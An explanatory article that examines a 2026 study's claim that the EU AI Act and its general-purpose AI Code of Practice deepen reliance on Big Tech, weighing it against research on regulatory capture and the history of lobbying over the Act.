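# Do the EU's AI rules deepen reliance on Big Tech? The 2026 warning and the evidence

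## The warning and the rules it concerns

The AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider. Since July 2025, providers have been able to follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

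On 21 August 2026 the journal *Internet Policy Review* published a critique of this arrangement by two political scientists, *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026). The paper compares the Act, the Code and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, and concludes that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of regulation, meaning that they help to run the rules that bind them. It warns of reliance on private infrastructure and of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. CircleID reported on the critique on 31 August in *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*.

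The two authors use "Big Tech" to mean mainly Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok. The Act does not single out these companies, and its duties apply to providers of every size, including European start-ups. A rule that suits providers in general therefore does not automatically favour Big Tech.

Reliance on these companies can mean at least three things, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Companies may help write the rules and decide how they apply. Authorities may need companies' information, expertise and cooperation to supervise them. Authorities may also depend, like everyone else who uses AI, on privately owned data centres, cloud services and specialised chips. For example, an EU office that drafted every rule without consulting companies could still be unable to examine a model unless its developer gave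 it access. A ministry could run its own services on a developer's cloud even if it were able to inspect that developer's model thoroughly.

The word "deepening" in the CircleID headline raises the question of whether the rules increase dependence, since a law can leave an existing dependence in place without making it worse. The answer depends on what the rules are compared with. Where no law applies, developers decide for themselves how to test their models and what to disclose, so even a rulebook that companies help to write reduces their freedom. But the same rulebook gives companies more say than a law whose details officials write alone. The Act regulates models and their uses and leaves the market for cloud services to other laws, but it could still deepen dependence on Big Tech for computing indirectly, for instance if the cost of compliance drove smaller competitors out.

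### Risk tiers and general-purpose models

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications, and sorts them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The next covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight, but not before December 2027. The limited-risk level mostly requires openness, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Everything else, including spam filters, carries minimal risk and few or no new duties.

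A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use; the same model can write a poem and rank job applicants. EU lawmakers therefore gave these models their own chapter, which places duties on the provider regardless of what its customers later do. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The scope clause, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere, such as in California.

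The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for GPAI providers. They must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and keep this documentation ready for the authorities. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightholders' decisions to reserve their works from data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

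The technical documentation stays with the company until an authority asks for it, so officials first learn about a model from the company's own account. This supports the concern about information. Oleart and Flores Moleón also object that enforcement is "reliant on these companies cooperating". That is true in practice, but Article 53 legally obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with a model-evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

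Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, and that could spread through the many products that contain them. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate the total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25.

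The provider first calculates whether its model meets the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model does not present systemic risks, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

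Article 55 adds duties for models in this group. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create. The provider must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

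### How a provider shows that it complies

Duties in this form require a company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example, but do not specify which tests its engineers should run or what result should stop a release. Someone has to supply that detail, and companies take part in making the rules by helping to do so. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers follow a code of practice, follow a harmonised standard, or demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

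The AI Office supervises the drafting of a code of practice. The amended text of *Article 56* allows the office to invite all GPAI providers and national authorities to participate. Civil society groups, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". This small difference in wording gives the providers that the rules will govern a stronger role than their critics. The same article requires the AI Office and the member states' representatives to aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people.

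The Commission must assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must publish the result. The 2025 Code has passed this assessment. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign it will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Providers may leave out chapters, but they then cannot use the Code to help demonstrate compliance on those subjects, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

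A harmonised standard has more legal force than a code of practice. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives a provider that follows it a presumption of conformity. This means authorities presume that the provider complies with its duties, to the extent that the standard covers them, unless they have grounds for concluding otherwise. A code of practice creates no such presumption, so signing the Code does not prove that a company obeys the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, made the lack of a presumption explicit and withdrew the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the Union.

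A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must present its own method to the Commission for assessment. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models is in place yet, so providers must in practice choose between the Code and their own method. This gives the Code more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) describe the Code as key to the Act's implementation.

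If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can fall back on imposing common rules. It would do this through an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that a committee of member-state representatives examines. Companies that pushed for an empty code would risk getting rules they had no part in writing. How much this deters them depends on whether they think the Commission would act.

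How public bodies divide the work also affects how much reliance matters. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, gives opinions, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's view when it assesses a code. National authorities oversee most AI systems, such as a hiring tool from a local software firm. Since July 2026, however, the AI Office has had exclusive charge of most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also has exclusive charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee such systems in some fields, including border control and the administration of justice. The standards bodies, chiefly the associations CEN and CENELEC, write technical texts but have no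 enforcement role.

This structure places supervision of the biggest AI companies largely with the AI Office, so they don't face 27 different interpretations of the law and can't seek out the weakest national regulator. But if the office lacks the staff or knowledge to question what a company tells it, national authorities have little formal power to compensate. They can ask the office to investigate a suspected breach by a system it supervises. The office must answer within four months, but it may decline to act if it gives its reasons.

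### Co-regulation and capture

This arrangement is called co-regulation. The law sets the goals, and the regulated companies help to work out or apply the detailed rules. Under self-regulation, companies choose the goals as well. The main argument for co-regulation is that developers know what their models can do and which tests are feasible, so officials working without them may write rules that are unworkable or out of date before they apply. The argument against it is that a company that knows more than its regulator can present the rule it prefers as the only practical one, and the regulator may have no way to tell. Oleart and Flores Moleón emphasize this risk, and they are right that expertise can be a form of power, but whether companies have used it to capture the EU's rules is a separate question.

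*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture strictly. An industry must, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own advantage, whether in the text of the law or in how officials apply it. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in New Rambler Review, Carpenter and Moss arrived at this definition because most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish what caused what.

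Their definition implies that an allegation of capture needs three things: an account of what regulation in the public interest would have looked like, a shift away from that baseline in a direction that favours industry, and evidence that industry caused the shift. A list of companies at a drafting meeting provides none of these, because companies can attend every session without getting their way, or get it through private meetings with ministers without attending at all.

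The hardest part is choosing a baseline. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is difficult to define and suggests looking to the statutes that elected lawmakers have passed. Here, that would mean judging the Code and its enforcement against the AI Act. But the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and also to support innovation and improve the EU's internal market. A company that wins a lighter reporting duty can therefore plausibly claim to serve one of these aims even while critics say it has damaged another.

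Comparing the Code with the Act also misses any influence lobbying had on the Act before its adoption, which would have to be traced through earlier proposals and drafts. Oleart and Flores Moleón go further. They fault the EU for never challenging the business model of companies that depend on extracting personal data, and by that standard the Act fell short from the start. People who accept the Act's goals and people who reject them could therefore agree on every fact about the Code and still disagree about capture.

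A change that favours industry may also have causes other than industry lobbying. When a requirement disappears between two drafts, companies or national governments may have pressed for its removal, or the drafters may have decided that it would not work. Timing, meeting records and a close match between a company's written demand and the text that followed help to separate these explanations, though none is conclusive alone.

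Regulatory capture can be partial. Moss and Carpenter describe it as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", in contrast to an older view that powerful firms inevitably bought their regulators. Industry might weaken the rules on copyright but not those on safety testing. Or it might fail to change a rule but still benefit because nobody enforces it.

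## What the August 2026 study examined and found

Oleart and Flores Moleón asked what vision of the future underlies the EU's approach to AI. They looked for it in the published texts of the Act, the Code and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the Commission produced in 2019. They did not interview anyone or compare drafts, and they did not try to trace who changed a rule, as showing capture in the strict sense would require.

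The study's central concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a term that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. It means a publicly shared picture of a desirable future that a society expects to reach through science and technology. People act on such pictures. A government that imagines a future of plentiful nuclear energy will train engineers, fund reactors and write safety rules for them, and may never seriously debate whether to build them.

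Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that technology can solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov criticised it in a 2013 book. If people disagreed about whether employers should let software rank job applicants, a technosolutionist would ask how accurate the software is and how to reduce its bias, and would leave aside whether employers should rank people this way. Oleart and Flores Moleón associate the habit with Silicon Valley and argue that the EU has adopted it.

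### How the coding worked

The authors read each text closely and sorted the relevant passages under eight headings, which they call dimensions:

- desired future (what AI is supposed to bring about)
- geopolitics (global competition, European autonomy and leadership)
- narrative justification (the values that justify intervening, such as security, trust or competitiveness)
- responsible actor (who may legitimately govern or implement AI)
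- AI as problem or solution
- related issues (policy fields such as elections or content moderation)
- risk (the kinds of threat)
- function attributed to AI (what AI should do in practice)

The headings came from the theory, but the authors also recorded patterns they had not expected.

For example, Commitment 1 in the Code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to create, implement and update a framework, a document that explains how the company will assess systemic risks and keep them acceptable. Oleart and Flores Moleón interpret this commitment in three ways, though a lawyer might see only a duty. They read it as part of the Code's desired future, in which companies continually update their safety documents. They also read it as a justification, because the reference to state-of-the-art methods lends the rules legitimacy. Finally, they argue that it makes the signatory a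 responsible actor, because the company writes and maintains the framework.

Coding of this kind depends on judgement. The authors cite numbered recitals, commitments and pages for their findings, so readers can check the passages and disagree. They do not report having a second person code the texts independently, which would have shown how often two careful readers agree.

Every numbered provision the study quotes from the Act is a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. Recitals suit a study of imaginaries because lawmakers use them to explain their aims, but they are a weaker guide to who holds power. The analysis leaves out the articles that let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine its provider, although these bear directly on whether companies share in running the rules.

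### What the authors found in each text

The authors judge the 2019 guidelines most favourably. In their reading, the guidelines spread responsibility across developers, executives, regulators and citizens, and cover risks including manipulation, unjustified surveillance, inequality and systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The guidelines make social and environmental well-being part of assessing an AI system and include a warning that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning. They also accommodate business interests, promising "responsible competitiveness" and presenting Europe as a future leader in ethical technology.

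The Act places most responsibility on providers and on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Oleart and Flores Moleón consider it significant that the Act never mentions Big Tech and singles out only small and medium-sized companies, as businesses that deserve simpler ways to comply. This is weak evidence, because general laws rarely name particular firms, and the Act does single out the providers of models with systemic risk. Their argument about recital 20 is stronger. The recital calls for "AI literacy" so that people can make informed decisions, and Oleart and Flores Moleón object that this makes individuals responsible for coping with a technology whose makers should be liable for it.

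The Act presents AI as beneficial in almost every field, from farming to justice, and its risk tiers as a way to let society enjoy those benefits. The authors' harshest criticism is of the phrase "human-centric", which the Act does not define. They ask whether the humans at the centre are Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk or the people who label training data for low pay. They call the phrase "political bullshit", meaning language designed to deceive the public and avoid hard trade-offs. This is a claim about what the drafters intended, which a reading of the final text cannot establish.

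Companies that sign the Code design the safety measures, monitor the risks and report the results, under the supervision of the AI Office. They assign responsibility inside the company, for example to a chief risk officer, and release a model only once its remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep an up-to-date report on each model, including its evaluation results and the outcome of deliberate attacks on it. The study concludes that under the Code, people are to trust an AI system because its maker has documented it, without public debate about what the system is for. It calls this "administrative humanism".

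The study also finds nothing in the Act or the Code about the workers who label data and moderate content, often in the Global South, or about the energy and water that data centres consume. It also finds nothing about the political economy of AI, meaning who owns it, who profits and who bears the costs. The criticism is right about labour and ownership, although a law modelled on product-safety rules would not normally cover them. It goes too far on the environment, because Article 1 of the Act lists environmental protection among the interests that the law protects, and Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption. A narrower criticism is still valid, because the Act sets no limit on that consumption and attaches no consequence to the documented figure.

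An earlier study of EU policy documents supports part of this reading. *What problems is the AI act solving?* (2024) used a method developed by the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, which works backwards from a proposed policy to the problem it assumes. It also found that EU policy presents AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and that sorting AI by risk allows the two views to coexist. But its conclusion was about Europe's image of itself as an exceptional policy-maker. The finding that EU policy presents AI in both ways therefore seems robust, but the conclusion drawn from it about the power of technology companies needs further support.

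### From described roles to "co-stewards"

Oleart and Flores Moleón argue roughly as follows. The EU presents AI as desirable and its risks as technical. This makes people with technical knowledge the natural ones to manage those risks, and most of them work for the providers. The Code therefore leaves risk assessment largely to the providers, and enforcement depends on their cooperation. As a result, the companies help produce the regulation that binds them, and citizens have little room to object on other than technical grounds.

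The study's term for such companies, "co-stewards", appears in the abstract and introduction without a formal definition, and is not used in the analysis. The nearest equivalent there is a quotation from the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who wrote in 2023, in the context of social media governance, about the image of platforms as "benevolent stewards of the public interest".

A building code makes builders responsible for the safety of a wall without giving them control over the code. They would have some control if they also decided how much weight the wall had to bear. Most commitments in the Code are duties like the builder's, but signatories also define their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which determine when a model is safe enough to release. This discretion is the best textual evidence in the paper for co-stewardship. The term therefore fits some commitments much better than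 others, a distinction the paper does not make.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the three texts belong to different genres, and the study acknowledges that they are neither equivalent nor equally important. Ethics guidelines can ask open questions about what AI is for because nobody has to prove compliance with them, whereas a compliance document has to specify what a company must do and what evidence it must keep. The Code would therefore probably contain more procedure than the guidelines even if no technology company had lobbied. Comparing the Code with compliance codes in other industries, or with its own earlier drafts, would separate the effect of genre from that of influence.

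Who wrote the texts also complicates the argument. Industry representatives sat in the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, and critics cited in the study called the result watered down. Independent experts drafted the Code. Yet the study finds the guidelines more open and the Code much more "industry-oriented". Company involvement in drafting is evidently a poor guide to how a text reads. One possible reason is that companies had less to lose from non-binding guidelines.

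The study's chronology is also a problem. The authors describe the guidelines and the Code as two stages of one trajectory, and then write that the Act "culminates this process". But the Code came after the Act, as a means of applying it. They may mean that the Act is the culmination in legal force, since it is the only binding text of the three. The correct order would have supported their thesis at least as well, because the Code, which gives companies the largest role, comes last.

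Some of the conclusion goes beyond the material. The authors write that their analysis shows Big Tech embedded in crisis response, content moderation, the implementation of international sanctions and "Trust & Safety", the work companies do to police abuse of their own services. The three texts contain little or nothing about most of these subjects. The claim may be true of the EU's rules against disinformation, a field in which both authors have published and where such subjects do come up, but this study has no coded evidence for it.

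A fair defence of the study is that it set out to examine imaginaries and never claimed to measure influence. Its abstract refers only to "risks" of regulatory capture. It could also be argued that legal texts do more than describe roles, because a rule that lets a company set its own risk criteria gives it a decision that somebody else could have made. The most effective influence may also leave few traces, since officials who already see AI as inevitable and its problems as technical do not need a lobbyist to tell them so. The contrast with 2019 supports this defence because it shows that a different EU text was possible.

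The reply supports the paper's cautious wording better than its bolder sentences. Elsewhere, the paper refers to "this regulatory capture" as an established fact and states that Big Tech lobbyists have succeeded in framing regulation as a technical matter. It cites research on lobbying, including a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that no other industry spends as much on lobbying in Brussels. That spending shows effort, but the paper does not connect any of it to a passage in the three texts. Under the test Carpenter and Moss proposed, the study offers a possible baseline in the 2019 guidelines and a shift away from it, but no evidence that industry caused the shift.

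Oleart and Flores Moleón's proposed alternatives follow from their wider criticism of the industry. They want the EU to challenge business models built on extracting personal data, and to reverse the privatisation of digital technology. They also call for a "decolonial" view of AI that takes account of labour and resources from the Global South, and cite the Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour helping to train ChatGPT. These are political goals more than plans for regulation, and the paper does not explain who would write the tests for a dangerous model if companies had no part in it. It is more concrete in its account of the 2019 guidelines, which proposed trying out the ethical requirements in selected organisations and gathering feedback from anyone with an interest.

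### What the study adds on infrastructure

None of the eight dimensions records who owns the data centres, chips or cloud services on which AI runs. The study did check where the texts overlook infrastructure, but leaving data centres out of a law does not show whether its enforcers depend on them. The paper discusses data centres mainly in relation to their demand for energy and water.

The paper's most direct claim on the subject is that the Code "institutionalises dependence on corporate infrastructures". That sentence comes at the end of the theory section, before the description of the method, and has no citation. CircleID's summary gave a more specific account, in which a small number of large providers control computing power, cloud services and technical expertise, and this concentration can leave authorities reliant on the companies they oversee. That mechanism is plausible, but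 the paper never sets it out in those terms and contains no market data. CircleID presented the co-steward argument as the paper's interpretation, not as a finding that companies had displaced regulators.

The support for the dependence claim comes mostly from other research, above all Kausche and Weiss's *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* (2025). Two passages that Oleart and Flores Moleón quote are not findings about AI. In the first, Kausche and Weiss write that companies become more indispensable, and better able to get their way, the more entrenched they are in public services. This is a theoretical expectation, which they state before presenting their evidence. The second, about intermediaries becoming the leaders in regulation, goes back to a general model of regulation by Kenneth Abbott and colleagues (2017), who limited it to certain settings.

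### Evidence from other methods

The study by Kausche and Weiss is still useful because it tries to find what caused a decision, which cannot be learned from the final texts alone. They used process tracing, a method that looks for evidence of causes by following a decision step by step. They followed Google and Meta through the making of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on illegal and harmful online content, from January 2020 to October 2022. They analysed 214 documents, including records of lobbying meetings that they obtained partly through freedom-of-information requests.

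The study found two sources of "platform power". One was institutional. Platforms had regulated themselves for two decades and provided services that no public body could readily replace, so officials needed their knowledge. Google met representatives of the two commissioners most involved 13 times, and Meta met them 11 times. Google also had an estimated 23 exchanges with members of the European Parliament, and Meta an estimated 16. The other source was the companies' use of ideas. They presented themselves as neutral technical experts and argued for "responsibility" in place of legal liability for what users post.

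Kausche and Weiss judged the outcome to be "weak regulatory capture". The public was better off than under the rules of 2000, but the new law mainly served the platforms, which kept their exemption from liability. This case comes much closer to meeting the test for capture. The strict plans that circulated in the Commission in 2019 provide a baseline, the Commission moved away from them, and there are records of companies pressing for that shift. Whether the companies' pressure caused the shift is still open to dispute. The exemption was already twenty years old, and the Commission refused to make platforms monitor everything users post on the separate ground that this could restrict freedom of expression. Kausche and Weiss also describe their work as building a theory, so they show that their mechanism fits the case but don't rule out others.

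The staffing problem also applies to AI. Kausche and Weiss cite press figures of about 123 Commission employees enforcing the Digital Services Act, when Meta and TikTok each had more than 1,000 people working on compliance. The legal structure is less comparable. Kausche and Weiss call platforms intermediaries because, under the Digital Services Act, they stand between the regulator and the users whose posts they police. Under the AI Act, a company such as OpenAI is itself the party whose conduct the regulator wants to control. Oleart and Flores Moleón apply the word "intermediaries" to AI providers without discussing this difference.

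They also draw on research into European security policy, which examined the role of the American data company Palantir in EU law enforcement and that of foreign technology firms in Gaia-X, a European cloud project. In both cases, companies described security problems as technical ones, which influenced whether officials saw them as necessary partners with compatible goals. Officials who rely on a company gain competence they lack but lose some control. The case studies show technosolutionist arguments influencing actual dealings between companies and governments, and Gaia-X directly concerns infrastructure, but neither case covers the supervision of AI models.

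Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) surveyed influence much more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which Oleart and Flores Moleón cite on industry's power over knowledge and public debate. The paper lists 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who move to companies), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and debate. The team looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The first period also included the final negotiations on the AI Act.

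The study found 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law. Almost half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). In eight articles, a government adopted the industry's framing and arguments about competitiveness also appeared. This independently supports the view that companies and officials pick up the language of innovation from each other.

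The totals are easy to misread because Birhane and colleagues selected articles about AI regulation, and several of their mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining of unfair rules, can occur without changing any regulation. The results also varied by source, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, although they refer in their conclusion to the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". Two people labelled each of the 100 articles independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Recognising capture therefore involves a lot of interpretation, even with a shared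 list of definitions.

One of those definitions covers direct involvement in rule-making, but only where a company takes part "without legal mandate or authorisation". Article 56 authorises providers to take part in drafting the Code, so their involvement would not count under this definition, however much influence they had. Oleart and Flores Moleón, however, are concerned with this legally permitted participation.

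*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policy-makers consider, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management. These are opinions about another country, but they suggest that people close to the policy process share Oleart and Flores Moleón's interest in framing. They also explain why a list of amendments won by lobbyists could miss much of what companies achieve.

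### A rival reading of the same law

A year before the August 2026 study, the same journal published a different explanation for the Act's procedural style. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) thought the Act was unlikely to become a global standard, as the EU's data protection law largely did. The Act is very procedural and leaves much open, which Crum saw as a reasonable response to a technology whose risks nobody yet understands well. This approach fits what the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance, in which authorities pursue broad common goals by different means, monitor the results and learn from one another.

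Crum also questioned two assumptions behind the warning about Big Tech. Companies may want regulation, because customers will not trust AI on the companies' word alone. And the AI market will not necessarily concentrate around a few giants as much of the internet economy did. If Crum is right on the first point, companies could be helping with a code because they want credible rules, not only because they want weak ones. Oleart and Flores Moleón cite the article only for its doubts about the Act's global reach and do not discuss its explanation.

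The two readings are compatible up to a point. Crum uses experimentalist governance to refer to learning between jurisdictions, so applying it to a regulator that learns from the companies it supervises extends the concept. Such a regulator needs independent ways to check what companies report, or it will learn only what they choose to tell it. The readings lead to different expectations about what happens once a text like the Code is in force. If open-ended rules are a response to uncertainty, officials should revise and tighten them as evidence accumulates, including evidence from outside the industry. If the rules reflect deference to companies, the companies' existing practices should become the standard.

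## From ethics guidelines to law, 2018 to 2024

Companies were helping to write EU policy on AI seven years before the Code appeared. In March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which would propose ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. The *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members. Individuals could apply in a personal capacity or to represent a shared interest, and companies, universities, trade unions and other organisations could apply for their own seats. The head of the Commission's digital department appointed the members, aiming for a balance of knowledge and interests. Only people who applied in a personal capacity had to declare possible conflicts of interest.

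The group that began work in June 2018 had 52 members. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 from companies, or 26 including lobby associations, and only four experts in ethics. Later counts differ slightly because some members left and the Commission replaced them. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, said the Commission had needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors.

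Officials originally planned for fewer company representatives and more civil society experts, according to internal documents described in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because one of its member unions gave up its own.

Big Tech's share of this influence is harder to measure. Google and IBM had seats, but so did Airbus, BMW, Nokia and Zalando. DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, also had one. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to Big Tech. Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe while serving in the group, told EUobserver that Google had never interfered. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of Big Tech and Big Tobacco,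 suggested that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because critics are less likely to apply for posts that the companies fund.

### The dispute over red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked for every reference to "non-negotiable" uses to be removed, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC also blamed industry, and named the director of DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl had both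 opposed the change and lost.

The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead. They still describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and state that a system should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off is possible. But the guidelines are voluntary, so developers decide whether such a trade-off is possible.

Metzinger called this kind of exercise "ethics washing", meaning that companies debate ethics to delay or prevent legislation. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission but was not a member of it, published a detailed reply, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She pointed out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law. The group also worked by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views, and every member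 signed although each had the right to publish a dissent. In its second report, in June 2019, the group asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance checks for AI with a significant impact on people's lives.

The point about consensus is weaker than it looks, because the rule stopped industry from imposing a text but also let a group block one by threatening to walk out. Metzinger says the red lines were lost this way. Smuha argues more convincingly that opinions on the most disputed questions often did not divide by sector. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent machines, and that the section ended up as a footnote.

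Later events also count against the charge of ethics washing, at least in its strong form. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a binding law that banned social scoring and some uses of facial recognition, restoring part of what industry had removed from the voluntary guidelines. The law did not restore the part on autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses. The guidelines may still have given companies more time, since the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish them. The Commission also dropped some of the group's ideas without help from the group's industry members. It declined to make environmental and social well-being a legal requirement, calling the idea "too vague for a legal act", which partly explains why Oleart and Flores Moleón found the guidelines broader than the Act.

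### How general-purpose AI entered the law

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, so it had no rules for general-purpose models. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes minutes in which the Commission explained that it had seen no need for a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated". The Council, where national governments negotiate, introduced the concept of general-purpose AI in November 2021. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed that providers of general-purpose systems assess their own compliance with a lighter set of requirements.

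Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose AI systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. It wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a system for a risky use. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. In September the US government sent the Czechs a paper with similar objections.

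The companies' objection had some merit, because a developer cannot test a model for every use customers might make of it. But a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, advised its members not to sign an industry letter against the proposals because it saw no benefit for them. Exempting developers would have left the work of compliance to the firms that use their models.

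In a white paper for EU officials, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. The draft Article 4c exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that a company could keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. It proposed that, to be exempt, providers should also have to regularly assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable steps against it. It also opposed a plan in Parliament to classify systems as high-risk if their text could pass for human writing, and suggested relying on the Act's transparency rules instead. The company later said that policymakers had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

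This paper illustrates what regulators gain and risk by consulting developers. OpenAI had found a real flaw in the draft, but its proposed fix would have left OpenAI exempt. The final Act still made something close to the company's second and third conditions mandatory, by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

In December 2022 the Council agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide how in a later implementing act. Companies that had asked to be excluded got a delay of at least 18 months.

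By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Parliament became the main target of lobbying. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed a high-risk label for systems that write complex texts without human oversight. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings with lobbyists on AI that month, the busiest of the year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Parliament's position in June replaced the automatic label with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", a term from a Stanford University paper for models that others can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

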